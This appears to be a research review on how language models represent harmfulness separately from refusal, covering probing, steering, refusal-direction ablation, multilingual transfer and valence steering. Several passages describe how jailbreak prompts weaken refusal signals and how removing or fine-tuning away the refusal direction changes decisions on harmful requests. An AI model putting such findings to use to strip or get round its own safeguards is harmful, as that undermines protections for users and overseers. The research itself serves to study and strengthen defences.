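A model's reply alone can't show whether recognising harm is separate from refusing, because it doesn't tell us whether the model judged the request harmful. If a model refuses to explain how to kill a Python process, it may have mistaken the request for a harmful one, or it may have judged the request harmless and refused anyway. Likewise, a model that accepts a harmful request may have missed the harm, or recognised it and complied anyway. Llorente-Saguer (2026) points out in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* that a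 model that recognises harm but doesn't refuse needs a different fix from one that never recognises it.

### Harmfulness at one token, refusal at another

Earlier work found a refusal direction in chat models. Steering a model along this direction makes it refuse harmless requests. Researchers often assumed that the direction also represented harm. They can't test this assumption with ordinary data, because models refuse most harmful requests and accept most harmless ones.

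Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected harmful instructions that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused, so that harmfulness and refusal no longer went together. They studied Llama2, Llama3 and Qwen2 chat models at two tokens, the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the whole prompt. The prompt ends with a few fixed tokens that the chat format adds after the instruction. The instruction is complete at both tokens, so either could hold information about all of it.

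At each token, the researchers found the centre of the activations for refused harmful instructions (c₁) and the centre for accepted harmless ones (c₂). They then checked which centre each exception was closer to. One of their measures was

s = cos(h, c₁) − cos(h, c₂),

which is positive when an activation h looks more like those of refused harmful instructions. The exceptions changed sides between the two tokens:

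| Exception | Closer cluster at the end of the instruction | Closer cluster at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Harmful | Accepted |
| Harmless but refused | Harmless | Refused |

Activations cluster by harmfulness at the end of the instruction and by refusal at the end of the prompt. The researchers also checked several neighbouring tokens, but both kinds of exception clustered by harmfulness in all three models only at the last token of the instruction.

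The exceptions make this better evidence than a high probe score on typical requests. Harmless requests that a model refuses probably tend to sound harmful, so a signal that tracked alarming words would have grouped them with the harmful ones. But Zhao and colleagues acknowledge a second explanation for the clusters at the end of the prompt. The model might still sort requests by harmfulness there but misclassify the exceptions, which would also explain why it wrongly accepts or refuses them. Only an intervention could distinguish the two explanations.

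### The reply inversion test

Subtracting the mean activation for harmless instructions from the mean for harmful ones, at the end of the instruction, gave a harmfulness direction. The refusal direction came from the end of the prompt. In Llama2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. But steering along either one made the models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone couldn't show that the directions do different things.

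Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a task in which a model that recognises harm should reply with an agreeable word. They put a request into a sentence such as "User wants to make a cake" and added: "Could this user prompt cause harm? Answer 'Certainly' if it could, otherwise 'No'." Their examples show the typical results:

| Request | Reply without steering | Steering | Reply with steering |
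|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Towards harmful | Certainly |
| Make a cake | No | Towards refusal | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | Away from harmful | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | Towards refusal | No |

The first row is good evidence that the harmfulness direction is more than a refusal direction. Steering along it produces refusals in an ordinary conversation but "Certainly" in this task. If steering only triggered refusal words, it should have made "No" more likely here. A change in how harmful the model judges the request to be explains both effects.

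Zhao and colleagues also conclude that steering along the refusal direction generally leaves the model's judgment of harm unchanged. A reader of their forum post asked what "refusal" meant in this task, since answering "No" to a question isn't declining to answer it. Zhao replied that the refusal rate here was the rate of "No" answers. Zhao thinks the direction mostly triggers the words that models learn to use when refusing. If the prompt didn't ask for "Certainly" or "No", Zhao would expect the model to sometimes decline to answer and sometimes reply with something like "No".

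The reply clears up the measurement but leaves a gap in the argument, because "No" is both a refusal word and the answer that means "harmless". Suppose the model answers "Certainly" when

J − R > 0,

where J is how harmful it judges the request to be and R is any push towards refusal words. For the cake, let J = −2 and R = 0, so the answer is "No". Steering that raises J by 5 gives 3, and the answer becomes "Certainly". Steering that raises R by 5 gives −7, and the answer is still "No". But now suppose that steering along the refusal direction raises R by 5 and J by 4. The model now judges the cake harmful (J = 2), yet the total is −3 and the answer is still "No". The test can't detect the change in judgment.

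The bomb example has the same problem. Steering towards refusal changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", which, taken literally, would mean the model had come to see bomb-making as harmless. That would be a strange effect for a direction that makes models refuse, so the steering probably just made the word "No" more likely. In that case, the answer doesn't show whether the model judged bomb-making to be harmful. Having the model reply with randomly assigned letters would avoid this problem.

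The test also doesn't check whether the model still represents the same concept after steering. If the model answers that a cake could cause harm, it may still represent an ordinary cake, or steering may have changed the concept to something more like a poisoned cake. A follow-up question asking the model what the user wants to make would help distinguish these possibilities.

In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) repeated the test on newer models. Steering along a harmfulness direction reversed 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B it reversed 23% at first, but none in a stricter version that matched the size of the push and compared it with a random direction. In that version, steering towards harm moved Llama's replies towards "safe". The causal evidence for a separate harmfulness direction therefore varies between models.

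### How far apart are the two signals?

If judging harm and refusing are separate, a model that doesn't refuse should still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Llorente-Saguer tested this in 12 small models from four families. Each family had a base model, an instruction-tuned model and a version of the instruction-tuned model that no longer refuses. Directions fitted to 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests distinguished harmful from harmless in other requests with an average AUC of 0.982. The AUC for each non-refusing version was within 0.003 of that for the matching instruction-tuned model, and base models did nearly as well.

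Other studies also suggest that recognising harm is separate from refusing. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) found that harmfulness can be decoded from base models, before instruction tuning, and that the parts of the network that push towards refusal do so more strongly and selectively afterwards. Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning chat models to accept harmful instructions barely changed the harm signal. They also found that some prompts that get past a model's refusals weaken the refusal signal without reversing the harm signal.

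The angle between the two directions is weaker evidence. In four chat models, Llorente-Saguer found an average angle of 73 degrees between a harm direction and a refusal direction, and called them nearly orthogonal. That angle corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.30, a substantial overlap in a space of about a thousand dimensions. The names "harm" and "refusal" may also exaggerate the difference. Llorente-Saguer built both directions by contrasting the same kinds of harmful and harmless requests, and both directions separated the two almost perfectly. One direction used activations at the last token of the prompt, and the other used the largest value of each activation entry across all tokens. The angle could therefore reflect how the activations were combined. Llorente-Saguer concludes that these measurements can't distinguish two features from two views of one.

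*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) compared the signals for harmfulness and refusal layer by layer in a multilingual model. Harmfulness was most readable in the middle layers. The change that accompanied refusal grew much larger in later layers, and its cosine similarity with the harm direction never exceeded 0.10. This is consistent with the model detecting harm first and preparing a refusal afterwards. But the near-orthogonality doesn't prove that refusal is independent of harm detection, because a later layer can read one direction and write its result along another.

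### Does one harm direction cover every kind of harm?

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that harmfulness directions may vary between risk categories, while refusal directions are more consistent. A general judgment of harm should look similar for a weapon and a scam. The harmfulness signal is therefore closer to an evaluation than the refusal signal is, but it also carries more information about the topic, like the clean–dirty directions that worked for kitchens but not for carpets.

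*Death by a Thousand Directions* (2025) trained separate probes for 55 kinds of harm, including racial hate, employment scams and weapons. The probes' directions lay mostly in a space of far fewer than 55 dimensions, and steering along the main direction of that space nearly eliminated harmful output with little loss of usefulness. Models plausibly have a large shared harm component and smaller components for particular kinds of harm.

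Refusal isn't perfectly uniform either. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports steering two models along directions for eleven categories of refusal. All the directions were about equally effective at producing refusals, and they differed mainly in how the model phrased them. For example, a model might cite the law for one kind of request and its own limitations for another. So refusal directions can carry information about the topic too, but this information seems to affect the wording of a refusal more than the decision to refuse.

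### Using the harm signal as a safety classifier

Zhao and colleagues turned the harm signal into a classifier called Latent Guard. It checks whether the activation at the end of an instruction is closer to the harmful cluster or the harmless one, regardless of whether the model is about to refuse. It can therefore flag a harmful request that the model would accept, or clear a harmless one that the model would refuse.

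They compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3, a separate 8-billion-parameter model that Meta trained to detect unsafe content. In Qwen2, Latent Guard correctly classified 75% of harmful requests that used persuasion, while Llama Guard 3 correctly classified only 17.8%. This suggests that Qwen2 often represented these requests as harmful when a dedicated classifier missed them.

On plainly worded requests, Llama Guard 3 instead did better than Latent Guard. When Llorente-Saguer set each classifier's threshold to wrongly flag 1% of harmless requests, Llama Guard 3 caught 93.2% of harmful requests and Latent Guard caught 57.6%. Their AUCs were much closer, at 0.994 and 0.959. Even on familiar data, a harm signal can rank requests well but still miss many harmful ones when false alarms must be rare.

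### When does refusal appear in training?

Reblitz-Richardson asked what information a refusal depends on. The main experiments used OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model. Its developer, Ai2, publishes versions saved during training, which made it possible to see when moral information and refusal first appear.

To find moral information, Reblitz-Richardson took the difference in mean activations between moral and neutral texts in each of three data sets. The study calls the space spanned by the three resulting directions the moral subspace. Like other contrasts with neutral text, this one captures whether a text is about morality at least as much as whether it describes something good or bad. Early in pretraining, at step 1,000, the directions already had a cosine similarity of 0.869 with their final pretrained form. The first stage of post-training rotated them by about 40 degrees, to a similarity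 of 0.757 with the base model's directions, and later stages hardly changed them.

The refusal direction has a much weaker precursor in the base model. Contrasting harmful and harmless requests there gives a possible precursor, but its cosine similarity with the chat model's refusal direction was only 0.155. Noisy estimates don't explain the low similarity, because both directions had a reliability of 0.99 when Reblitz-Richardson split the requests in half and compared the results. The similarity was still above chance, since matched random directions rarely exceeded 0.070. The weak match is consistent with Du's earlier finding that refusal directions transfer poorly from base models.

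The 0.155 for refusal is more fairly compared with the 0.757 for moral information, because both measure how much survived post-training. Reblitz-Richardson instead compares it with 0.999, which measures how stable moral information was at the end of pretraining. The gap between 0.155 and 0.757 is still large, and it supports the claim that post-training mostly builds refusal anew and only reorients moral information.

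### What information does a refusal use?

To trace how moral information affects refusal, Reblitz-Richardson used 42 pairs of similar requests with opposite verdicts. A typical pair would be a request for help embezzling an employer's funds and one for help managing them honestly. Reblitz-Richardson moved information from one request into the other, then measured how far the activation just before the reply shifted along the refusal direction and along a second direction that separates approving judgments from disapproving ones.

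If h and h* are the activations for the two requests, a full swap adds the whole difference h* − h. A restricted swap adds only

P_k(h* − h),

where P_k keeps the part of the difference that lies within k moral directions. Dividing the effect of the restricted swap by the effect of the full one gives the share that those directions carry:

| Moral directions swapped | Share of the effect on judgment | Share of the effect on refusal |
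|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Swapping more moral directions kept increasing the effect on judgment, but the effect on refusal stopped growing after three. Swapping a single harm direction produced 0.33 of the full effect on refusal, more than swapping the 16 moral directions did. This is possible because the harm direction lies only partly within the moral subspace. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on a harm signal and makes little use of the broader moral information.

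The second half of this conclusion has better support than the first. If the harm direction accounts for a third of the effect, most of what moves the refusal reading is still unidentified and could include information about topic or wording. None of the ten attention heads that contributed most to the refusal reading clearly carried harm or moral content.

The sample is also small, with 23 original pairs and a later set of 19 that was inconclusive by itself. Reblitz-Richardson estimates the overall difference between the shares for judgment and refusal at 0.21, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.39. That interval includes zero, and resolving the difference would take about 140 pairs. The experiment also measured positions along internal directions, not the model's replies. In a related test that varied how harmful the user's intention was, OLMo-3 refused even the most harmful requests only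 about 17% of the time.

Other models gave different results. In Llama-3.1-8B, the moral directions accounted for 0.85 of the effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on judgment, while the harm direction accounted for 0.59 of the effect on refusal. Llama's refusals therefore seem to depend on broad moral information. Reblitz-Richardson measured this at an earlier layer than the main OLMo-3 result, but at that layer the moral directions in OLMo-3 accounted for only 0.43 of the effect on refusal and 0.53 on judgment.

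Qwen2.5-7B fell in between. The moral directions carried 0.54 of the effect on refusal, compared with 0.38 for the harm direction, so refusal seems to use more than the harm signal. The 19 pairs tested were too few to show whether refusal uses as much moral information as judgment does.

The evidence for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B is only correlational. While the model was writing its reasoning, its refusal direction had a similarity of 0.49 with the harm direction and 0.13 with the rest of the moral subspace. The similarity with harm was 0.977 at the end of the instruction, but this figure means little because the two directions came from overlapping sets of requests. A separate test showed that the model's written reasoning can change its decision. When Reblitz-Richardson supplied reasoning that described a harmless request as harmful, GPT-OSS refused in all seven cases.

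### Moral judgment without the refusal direction

The most direct test of whether recognising harm is causally separate from refusing removes the refusal direction and checks whether the model can still make moral judgments. OLMo-3 could. On 48 questions about right and wrong, it scored 0.73 with the direction and 0.75 without it, a difference of one answer. Another run gave 0.75 before removal and 0.79 after.

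Reblitz-Richardson also reports that the model's moral "comprehension" was intact, meaning that there was no change in how accurately a linear probe detected moral content or in how many dimensions that content occupied. But the probe had scored 100% at every stage of training that Reblitz-Richardson examined, so it would be unlikely to detect modest damage. The probe also shows only that moral content can be decoded. The 48 questions are better evidence because they measure what the model does.

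Removing the direction from OLMo-3 in a different way gives further evidence that refusal is separate from moral judgment. It changed the model's decision on 50 of 100 harmful requests, more often towards refusing than away from it, while accuracy on 120 moral questions stayed at about 0.75.

Judgment may influence refusal, though. Removing the judgment direction raised the refusal rate from 62% to 74%, while removing random directions had no effect. This suggests that refusal relies on something judgment also uses, but Reblitz-Richardson notes that the judgment direction might just lie close to something that controls refusal.

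Llama was again the exception. Removing its refusal direction lowered its score on the 48 questions from 0.75 to 0.604, or seven more wrong answers, while removing random directions of the same size left the score at about 0.747. Since Llama's refusals use broad moral information, its refusal direction probably contains some of that information. Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 0.875 to 0.812, which was within the range for random directions. Refusal and moral judgment are therefore largely separable in OLMo-3 and perhaps in Qwen, but not in Llama.

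### Tying the two together

If a model can recognise harm and still fail to refuse, one defence is to train it to refuse when it recognises harm. *HARC* (Chua and Wu, 2026), a training method from Microsoft, does this for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Chua and Wu first compared the harmfulness and refusal directions at each layer, and report that the two are closely aligned in the middle layers and furthest apart in the late ones. A single cosine similarity therefore can't describe their relationship across layers.

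The training adds a penalty that pushes activations at selected layers to register on both directions together. It applies the penalty to the model's own reply as well as the user's prompt, because *HARC* found that a model can recognise harmful content while writing it even when it didn't recognise the request as harmful. Of the seven methods that Chua and Wu compared, theirs had the best balance of safety, general ability and willingness to answer harmless requests.

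The improvement doesn't by itself show that coupling the directions helped, because the same training also teaches the model to write refusals to harmful prompts and keeps its answers to harmless ones close to the originals. In *LLM-VA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues take a similar approach without this extra training. They find that the model's judgment that a request is safe and its decision to answer lie along nearly orthogonal directions, and they adjust the model's weights to align them. Both defences make refusal depend more on the model's judgment of harm, so the model becomes less likely to answer a request it wrongly judges to be harmful.

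## Do these directions hold on new topics, wordings and languages?

Defences that tie refusal to a harmfulness direction rely on that direction working on requests other than those used to find it. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this for harm probes in *False Sense of Security*. They trained a classifier on last-layer activations at the last token to separate harmful from harmless requests. Its accuracy was above 98% when the test requests came from the same collections as the training requests.

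They then tested probes on three collections that had played no part in training: Dolly, which is harmless, and HarmBench and AdvBench, which are harmful. The harmless training requests always came from a collection called Alpaca. The table gives the percentage of requests that the probes classified correctly in three of the seven models:

| Model | Harmful training requests | Familiar data | Dolly | HarmBench | AdvBench |
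|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5 | 86.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.2 | 7.5 | 15.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | BeaverTailsEval | 100.0 | 79.2 | 16.5 | 21.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 89.8 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 87.6 | 21.0 | 36.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.8 | 2.5 | 6.9 |

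Some of this failure could come from a badly placed threshold. A threshold that Tsatsos set to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in another collection, although the probes still ranked those prompts better than chance. But in 9 of Wang and colleagues' 14 combinations of model and training data, the probe did worse than chance at its own threshold, flagging a larger share of Dolly's harmless requests than of HarmBench's harmful ones.

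A plausible reason is that the harmful training requests were mostly questions, while Alpaca consists mostly of instructions. AdvBench's harmful requests are also instructions, so a probe that had learned to distinguish questions from instructions would classify them as harmless.

### Harmful wording without the harm

Wang and colleagues also trained a simple classifier that only counts words and short phrases. On familiar data, it was 84% to 100% accurate, and usually above 95%. Vocabulary is therefore enough to tell the collections apart, but this doesn't show that the probes rely on it.

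In a more direct test, GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of each request with something innocent but kept the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these "cleaned" requests as harmless. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, a probe trained on AdvBench and Alpaca was 99.5% accurate on the original data but flagged 79% of the cleaned AdvBench requests as harmful. When GPT-4o paraphrased the cleaned requests to change their structure, the same probe classified 96% of them as harmless.

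Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned patterns of phrasing and trigger words instead of harmfulness. The results on the cleaned requests are strong evidence for this, and so are the results on XSTest, where the probes flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts, which contain alarming words. The paraphrases are weaker evidence. Probes of this kind also classified most unfamiliar harmful requests as harmless, so they may have classified the paraphrases as harmless just because the wording was unfamiliar. Paraphrasing the original harmful requests in the same way would test this.

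### What models answer when asked directly

Wang and colleagues then asked three of the models whether requests were safe. The models correctly classified 99.8% to 100% of the harmless requests and 96.5% to 99.8% of the harmful ones. The models can therefore tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but the probe detects something else. The contrast would be stronger if the researchers had also asked about the cleaned requests, since wording alone is enough to classify most requests in the original collections.

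A model may also work out whether a request is harmful only when a question requires it, in which case a probe on the request alone would detect little. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added an instruction after the user's message to classify it as malicious or benign, then read the activation at the end of the instruction. They trained probes on several collections and tested them on a collection left out of training. The instruction raised the average AUC by 3.8 points in a Llama model, 3.2 in a Gemma model and 0.6 in a Qwen model.

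Asking the model to label the message "A" or "B", without explaining the letters, helped about as much (3.6, 2.7 and 1.2 points). Naming the real classes helped more only when false alarms had to be rare. So most of the benefit seems to come from preparing the model to classify something, rather than from asking it about harm.

Without any added instruction, directions in the Llama and Qwen models transferred to sources left out of training with AUCs of 0.93 and 0.96. In Gemma, adding the instruction raised the AUC from 0.74 to 0.93. These probes did much better than those of Wang and colleagues, which were each trained on only one harmful dataset. The two studies used different measures, but the gap suggests that narrow training data caused much of the failure in Wang and colleagues' probes.

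### Same topic, opposite verdict

Even a varied collection may let a probe rely on topic. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tested this with pairs of requests on the same topic, one harmful and one legitimate. For example, one request might involve analysing a malicious program during an authorised investigation, and the other adapting it for an attack. In five models, directions built from AdvBench and Alpaca had AUCs of at least 0.996 on ordinary harmful and harmless requests, but only 0.70 to 0.86 on 70 matched pairs.

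The directions still scored the harmful request higher in 83% to 93% of pairs, but thresholds that caught at least 94% of the harmful requests also flagged 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones. This can happen if the score is the sum of one part that depends on the topic and another that depends on whether the request is harmful. Suppose requests about malware get 8 points for their topic and requests about tax fraud get 4, and each request then gains 1 if it is harmful or loses 1 if it is legitimate. Each harmful request outscores its legitimate partner, but any threshold low enough to flag the harmful tax fraud request (5) also flags the legitimate malware request (7).

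New probes that Schwarz trained on matched pairs recovered the distinction in all three models tested, so the activations contained information that the original directions had missed. But language models wrote the pairs, so the new probes may have learned phrases typical of legitimate work.

### Valence on other kinds of text

Valence directions seem to transfer better than harm probes. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* describes an axis built from paraphrases of nine emotional stories. The axis ranked positive texts above negative ones with AUCs of 0.80 to 0.86 on three sets of film reviews, 0.94 on business reviews and 0.93 on tweets. When the researchers replaced the stories' content words with nonsense words, the new axis performed at chance on film reviews, so the stories' sentence structure can't explain the result.

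The same method worked poorly for toxicity, with an AUC of 0.59 on real online comments. The researchers suggest that toxicity may need more than one direction, or that the model-written toxic stories were too mild. Reading valence in new text is also easier than changing a verdict about it. Most sentiment directions had only a modest effect on real reviews.

### Valence in English, Polish and French

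Sikora, Lenartowicz and Plisiecki (2026), in *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis*, compared valence across languages using static word embeddings, not activations from a language model. A static embedding gives each word one fixed vector, whatever its context. The vectors for each language came from separate training, followed by a rotation that brings translations close together. In each language, the researchers fitted directions to people's ratings of words, including ratings of dominance, or how much in control a word makes people feel. The 95% intervals for the cosine similarities between languages were:

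| Languages | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| English and Polish | 0.87–0.89 | 0.79–0.82 | 0.64–0.72 |
| English and French | 0.69–0.80 | 0.64–0.73 | No French ratings |
| Polish and French | 0.64–0.75 | 0.65–0.74 | No French ratings |

Sikora and colleagues conclude that valence is the most widely shared of the three dimensions. Their results clearly support this only for the English-Polish pair. The intervals overlap for English and French, and valence and arousal do not visibly differ for Polish and French. The French word list also had only 993 words, compared with 13,541 in English.

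The similarity comes partly from the rotation, which places "wasp" near its Polish translation. If speakers of both languages dislike wasps, the two valence directions will tend to match even if the embeddings don't encode value separately.

Evidence from language-model activations is mixed on whether these directions hold across languages. In *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG*, the valence axes for English and Spanish had a cosine similarity of 0.47, but those for English and French had a similarity of only 0.16. Axes built from Japanese, Arabic and Russian stories classified English film reviews at chance in Qwen3-4B. In mT0, a small model trained on many languages, axes built from those three languages did better than the axis built from English stories. *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports much higher similarities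 across five languages, 0.94 to 0.96 in Qwen3-8B and 0.85 to 0.93 in Llama-3.1-8B. But those vectors make a model perform the task of detecting emotions, so they may be similar because the task is the same.

### Harmfulness in other languages

Models often refuse fewer harmful requests in languages with little training data. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026), which covers 23 languages, attributes this to models failing to act on harm they still represent. Its harmless requests came from the Alpaca dataset, so they differed from the harmful ones in other ways besides harmfulness.

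Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, compared the Alpaca requests with the look-alike prompts in XSTest. They trained probes on English prompts and tested them on machine translations into nine languages. With the Alpaca requests, the AUC in Qwen2.5-7B was at least 0.977 in every language. With the XSTest prompts, it was 0.993 in French and 0.931 in Hindi, but 0.786 in Swahili and 0.561 in Amharic, close to chance. Results were similar in Aya Expanse.

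Poor translation doesn't fully explain the drop. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese had similar translation-quality scores, yet switching to XSTest lowered the AUC by 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. Languages whose words split into more tokens tended to do worse, but with only nine languages, Balani and Panda could not separate this from the effect of less training data.

However, the test prompts were translations of the prompts used to train the probe. The probe may score well in French only because it has memorised which requests are harmful and the model represents each request similarly in both languages. The low score in Amharic may reflect the model's poor understanding of the requests as a whole, rather than a specific failure to represent harmfulness. Testing the probe on requests it was not trained on in any language would help distinguish these explanations.

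Refusal directions also transfer unevenly. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) found that transfer depends on safety training in the source language. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that transfer fails in four African languages when requests express harm in culturally local terms.

### How reliably does steering work on individual inputs?

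A steering vector can shift a model's answers in the right direction on average but still shift many of them the wrong way. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how often this happens in Llama 2 7B chat. They used 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about traits such as honesty, potentially dangerous behaviours and attitudes to politics and ethics. For each question, they computed

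m = logit(answer showing the behaviour) − logit(other answer)

with and without steering. Steering should raise m, but it lowered m for about a third of the questions. The share ranged from 3% to 50% between question sets. At 50%, the vector is as likely to push an answer the wrong way as the right way.

A steering vector averages the differences between activations for the two answers to each question, and those differences can point in different directions. Suppose the difference is +3 along some axis for two questions and −1 for a third. The average is 5/3, so steering with it pushes the third question the wrong way. Braun and colleagues found that steering was more reliable when the individual differences pointed in similar directions and when the two kinds of answer were well separated along the vector. Researchers can check both before they steer. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering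 Vectors in Language Models* concludes that steering is unreliable when no single direction approximates the behaviour well.

These figures come from one older model and do not cover sentiment or the harmfulness of requests. The closest measurement for harmfulness is Reblitz-Richardson's repeat of the reply inversion test, in which the effect of steering varied between models. For valence, Radwan found that adding the valence direction steered Llama and Mistral models but not Qwen or Gemma models. Yet removing that direction damaged Qwen3-8B's sentiment classification far more than Llama's, so a model can depend on a direction even when adding it does not steer the model.

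### Which fitting choices go with better transfer?

The best-supported way to make these directions generalize is to fit them on varied data. Gilg and colleagues' preference vector worked on topics left out of the fitting, and fitting it on several personas improved its predictions for new personas. Radwan found that a valence direction built from the nine emotion words alone performed at chance on film reviews, and that useful directions needed about 20 passages per emotion. Adding passages increases both the amount and the variety of text, so this result doesn't show which matters.

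Matched pairs also help, but they remove only the shortcuts their designers thought of. For example, Tsatsos's probes were trained on XSTest's matched prompts, yet their advantage over a text-only classifier was smaller on prompts from another source.

The evidence on where to read the activation is only suggestive. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) compared probes on the output of attention with probes on the residual stream in Llama-3.1-8B. Both were about 90% accurate on familiar data, but on unfamiliar data accuracy fell to 65% for the attention probes and 60% for the residual stream probes. Braun and colleagues built steering vectors from seven kinds of prompt, reading activations at the answer for some and just before it for others. Cosine similarities between the vectors were as low as 0.07, but no kind of prompt clearly worked best.

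Changing the layer did not fix Wang and colleagues' probes. Those trained on BeaverTailsEval detected 32% to 46% of AdvBench's requests from a middle layer and 34% to 43% from the last. But the best layer depends on both the model and the test. In Radwan's study, the valence direction worked about two-thirds of the way through Llama-3-8B, while in Qwen3-8B it did no better than chance halfway through but worked near the end. Balani and Panda's English probes did best at layer 13 of 28 when the harmless requests were easy to tell from the harmful ones, and at layer 23 when the two were similar. In Aya Expanse, the corresponding layers were 3 and 20 of 32. A researcher who chooses a layer using easy examples may therefore pick one where the network's activations reflect the wording of a request but not yet whether it is harmful.

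## Does editing the evaluation change behaviour and leave recognition intact?

A direction may predict evaluation well on new topics, yet editing it may also change the model's recognition of the concept. To test this for wasps, a researcher would add the direction to the model's activations at tokens that mention wasps, then check whether the model rates wasps higher or chooses wasp-related tasks more often. Under the same edit, the researcher would ask the model to name the insect from a description, define it and answer factual questions about it. The researcher would then repeat both sets of tests with random directions of the same length.

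The recognition questions have to be hard enough to reveal damage. If the model's logit for "wasp" is 8 above its logit for "hornet", it chooses "wasp" over "hornet" with a probability of 99.97%. An edit that cuts the gap to 3 still leaves the probability at 95%. Accuracy would look perfect in both cases even though the edit removed most of the gap, so the researcher should record the gap too.

The test should also include both questions whose right answer is "yes" and questions whose right answer is "no". *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) steered a model against sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever a user believes. Agreement with both sides of contested opinions collapsed, as intended, but agreement with plain facts, such as that the Earth is round, also fell by 20%. A test that used only false claims would have missed this, because the model rarely agreed with those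 even before steering.

Few studies look for such damage. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) reports that papers that steer a single concept typically measure only the effect on that concept, and proposes subtracting the effect on other values. A judge compares steered and unsteered responses. The net effect is how often the steered response puts more emphasis on the target value, minus how often it puts more emphasis on the other values. If both figures are 80%, the net effect is zero, which means the steering is not specific to the target.

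Researchers who check for side effects usually test general ability. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) offers a set of tests for language quality, general task performance and safety. Yu and colleagues gave their morally steered models 2,000 questions from MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and report that performance held up. In *From Syntax to Emotion*, Shu, Singh and ElSherief (2026) steered emotion features to make models better at recognising emotions, and largely preserved their language ability. These tests don't check whether the model still recognises the item whose evaluation was edited.

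### Giving value to a meaningless label

An item like a wasp already has a value, which the edit has to overcome. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) avoids this by using labels such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2", which mean nothing to the model beforehand. In each session, the model "visits" two zones six times each. On every visit, the prompt names the zone and asks for a few sentences about the model's present experience there. Berg and Kaiser steer the model along a valence vector during visits to one zone but not the other. Then they turn the steering off and ask the model which zone to continue in.

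Berg and Kaiser built the valence vector from short first-person passages about four pleasant states (contentment, flow, relief and serenity) and four unpleasant ones (distress, frustration, weariness and dread), with 56 passages for each. They took the difference between the average activations for pleasant and unpleasant passages, then removed from it the ten main directions of variation among 96 neutral passages, much as Sofroniew and colleagues did for the emotion vectors. They looked for the strongest push along this vector that still let each model write coherently. At full strength, the push was 30% as long as a typical activation in OLMo-2-32B, the model they studied most closely, and 15% to 70% as long in the other six models.

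The model's choices followed the steering, but the text it wrote could be enough to explain this. OLMo described a serene forest with birdsong under positive steering, and flickering lights and a crushing silence under negative steering. When the unsteered model was given these transcripts, it still favoured the zone with the more pleasant descriptions.

### Same words, different stored computation

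The decisive experiment keeps the text fixed. The model first writes all twelve descriptions without steering. The researchers then run the finished transcript through the model again and steer only at the tokens for visits to one of the zones. They don't steer when the model chooses.

What differs is the key–value cache. For every token it processes, a transformer stores vectors called keys and values, which later tokens use to decide where to copy information from and what to copy. Steering changes the stored vectors for one zone's visits, and the model reads them when it answers the final question. Berg and Kaiser measured its preference as

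m = log p(steered zone) − log p(other zone)

and subtracted the value of m for the same transcript without steering. In one session, the model already favoured Zone W6, with m = 1.78, or odds of about 6 to 1. Positive steering during the visits to W6 raised m to 3.53, or odds of about 34 to 1, although not a word of the transcript had changed.

In OLMo, the preference for the steered zone rose steadily as steering went from strongly negative to strongly positive. Steering had robust effects in five of the seven models (OLMo-2-32B, Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3-14B, Mistral-Small-24B and Llama-3.1-8B), but not in Qwen3-32B or Gemma-3-27B. The researchers also tried much weaker steering in three of the five, and the effect was still detectable at one thirty-second of full strength. In OLMo, that is a push of about 1% of the length of an activation.

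Another version left out the description of the zone. Each visit consisted only of the statement "You are now in" followed by the zone's name, with an empty reply. The valence vector still had a larger effect than any of 24 random directions in every model except Gemma.

### Is the effect specific to valence?

Berg and Kaiser asked which zone the model would prefer to avoid, to test whether steering only makes a zone more prominent and so more likely to be named. If so, positive steering would make the model name the steered zone in answer to both this question and the original one. Instead, the effect reversed in every model that had shown it with the original question.

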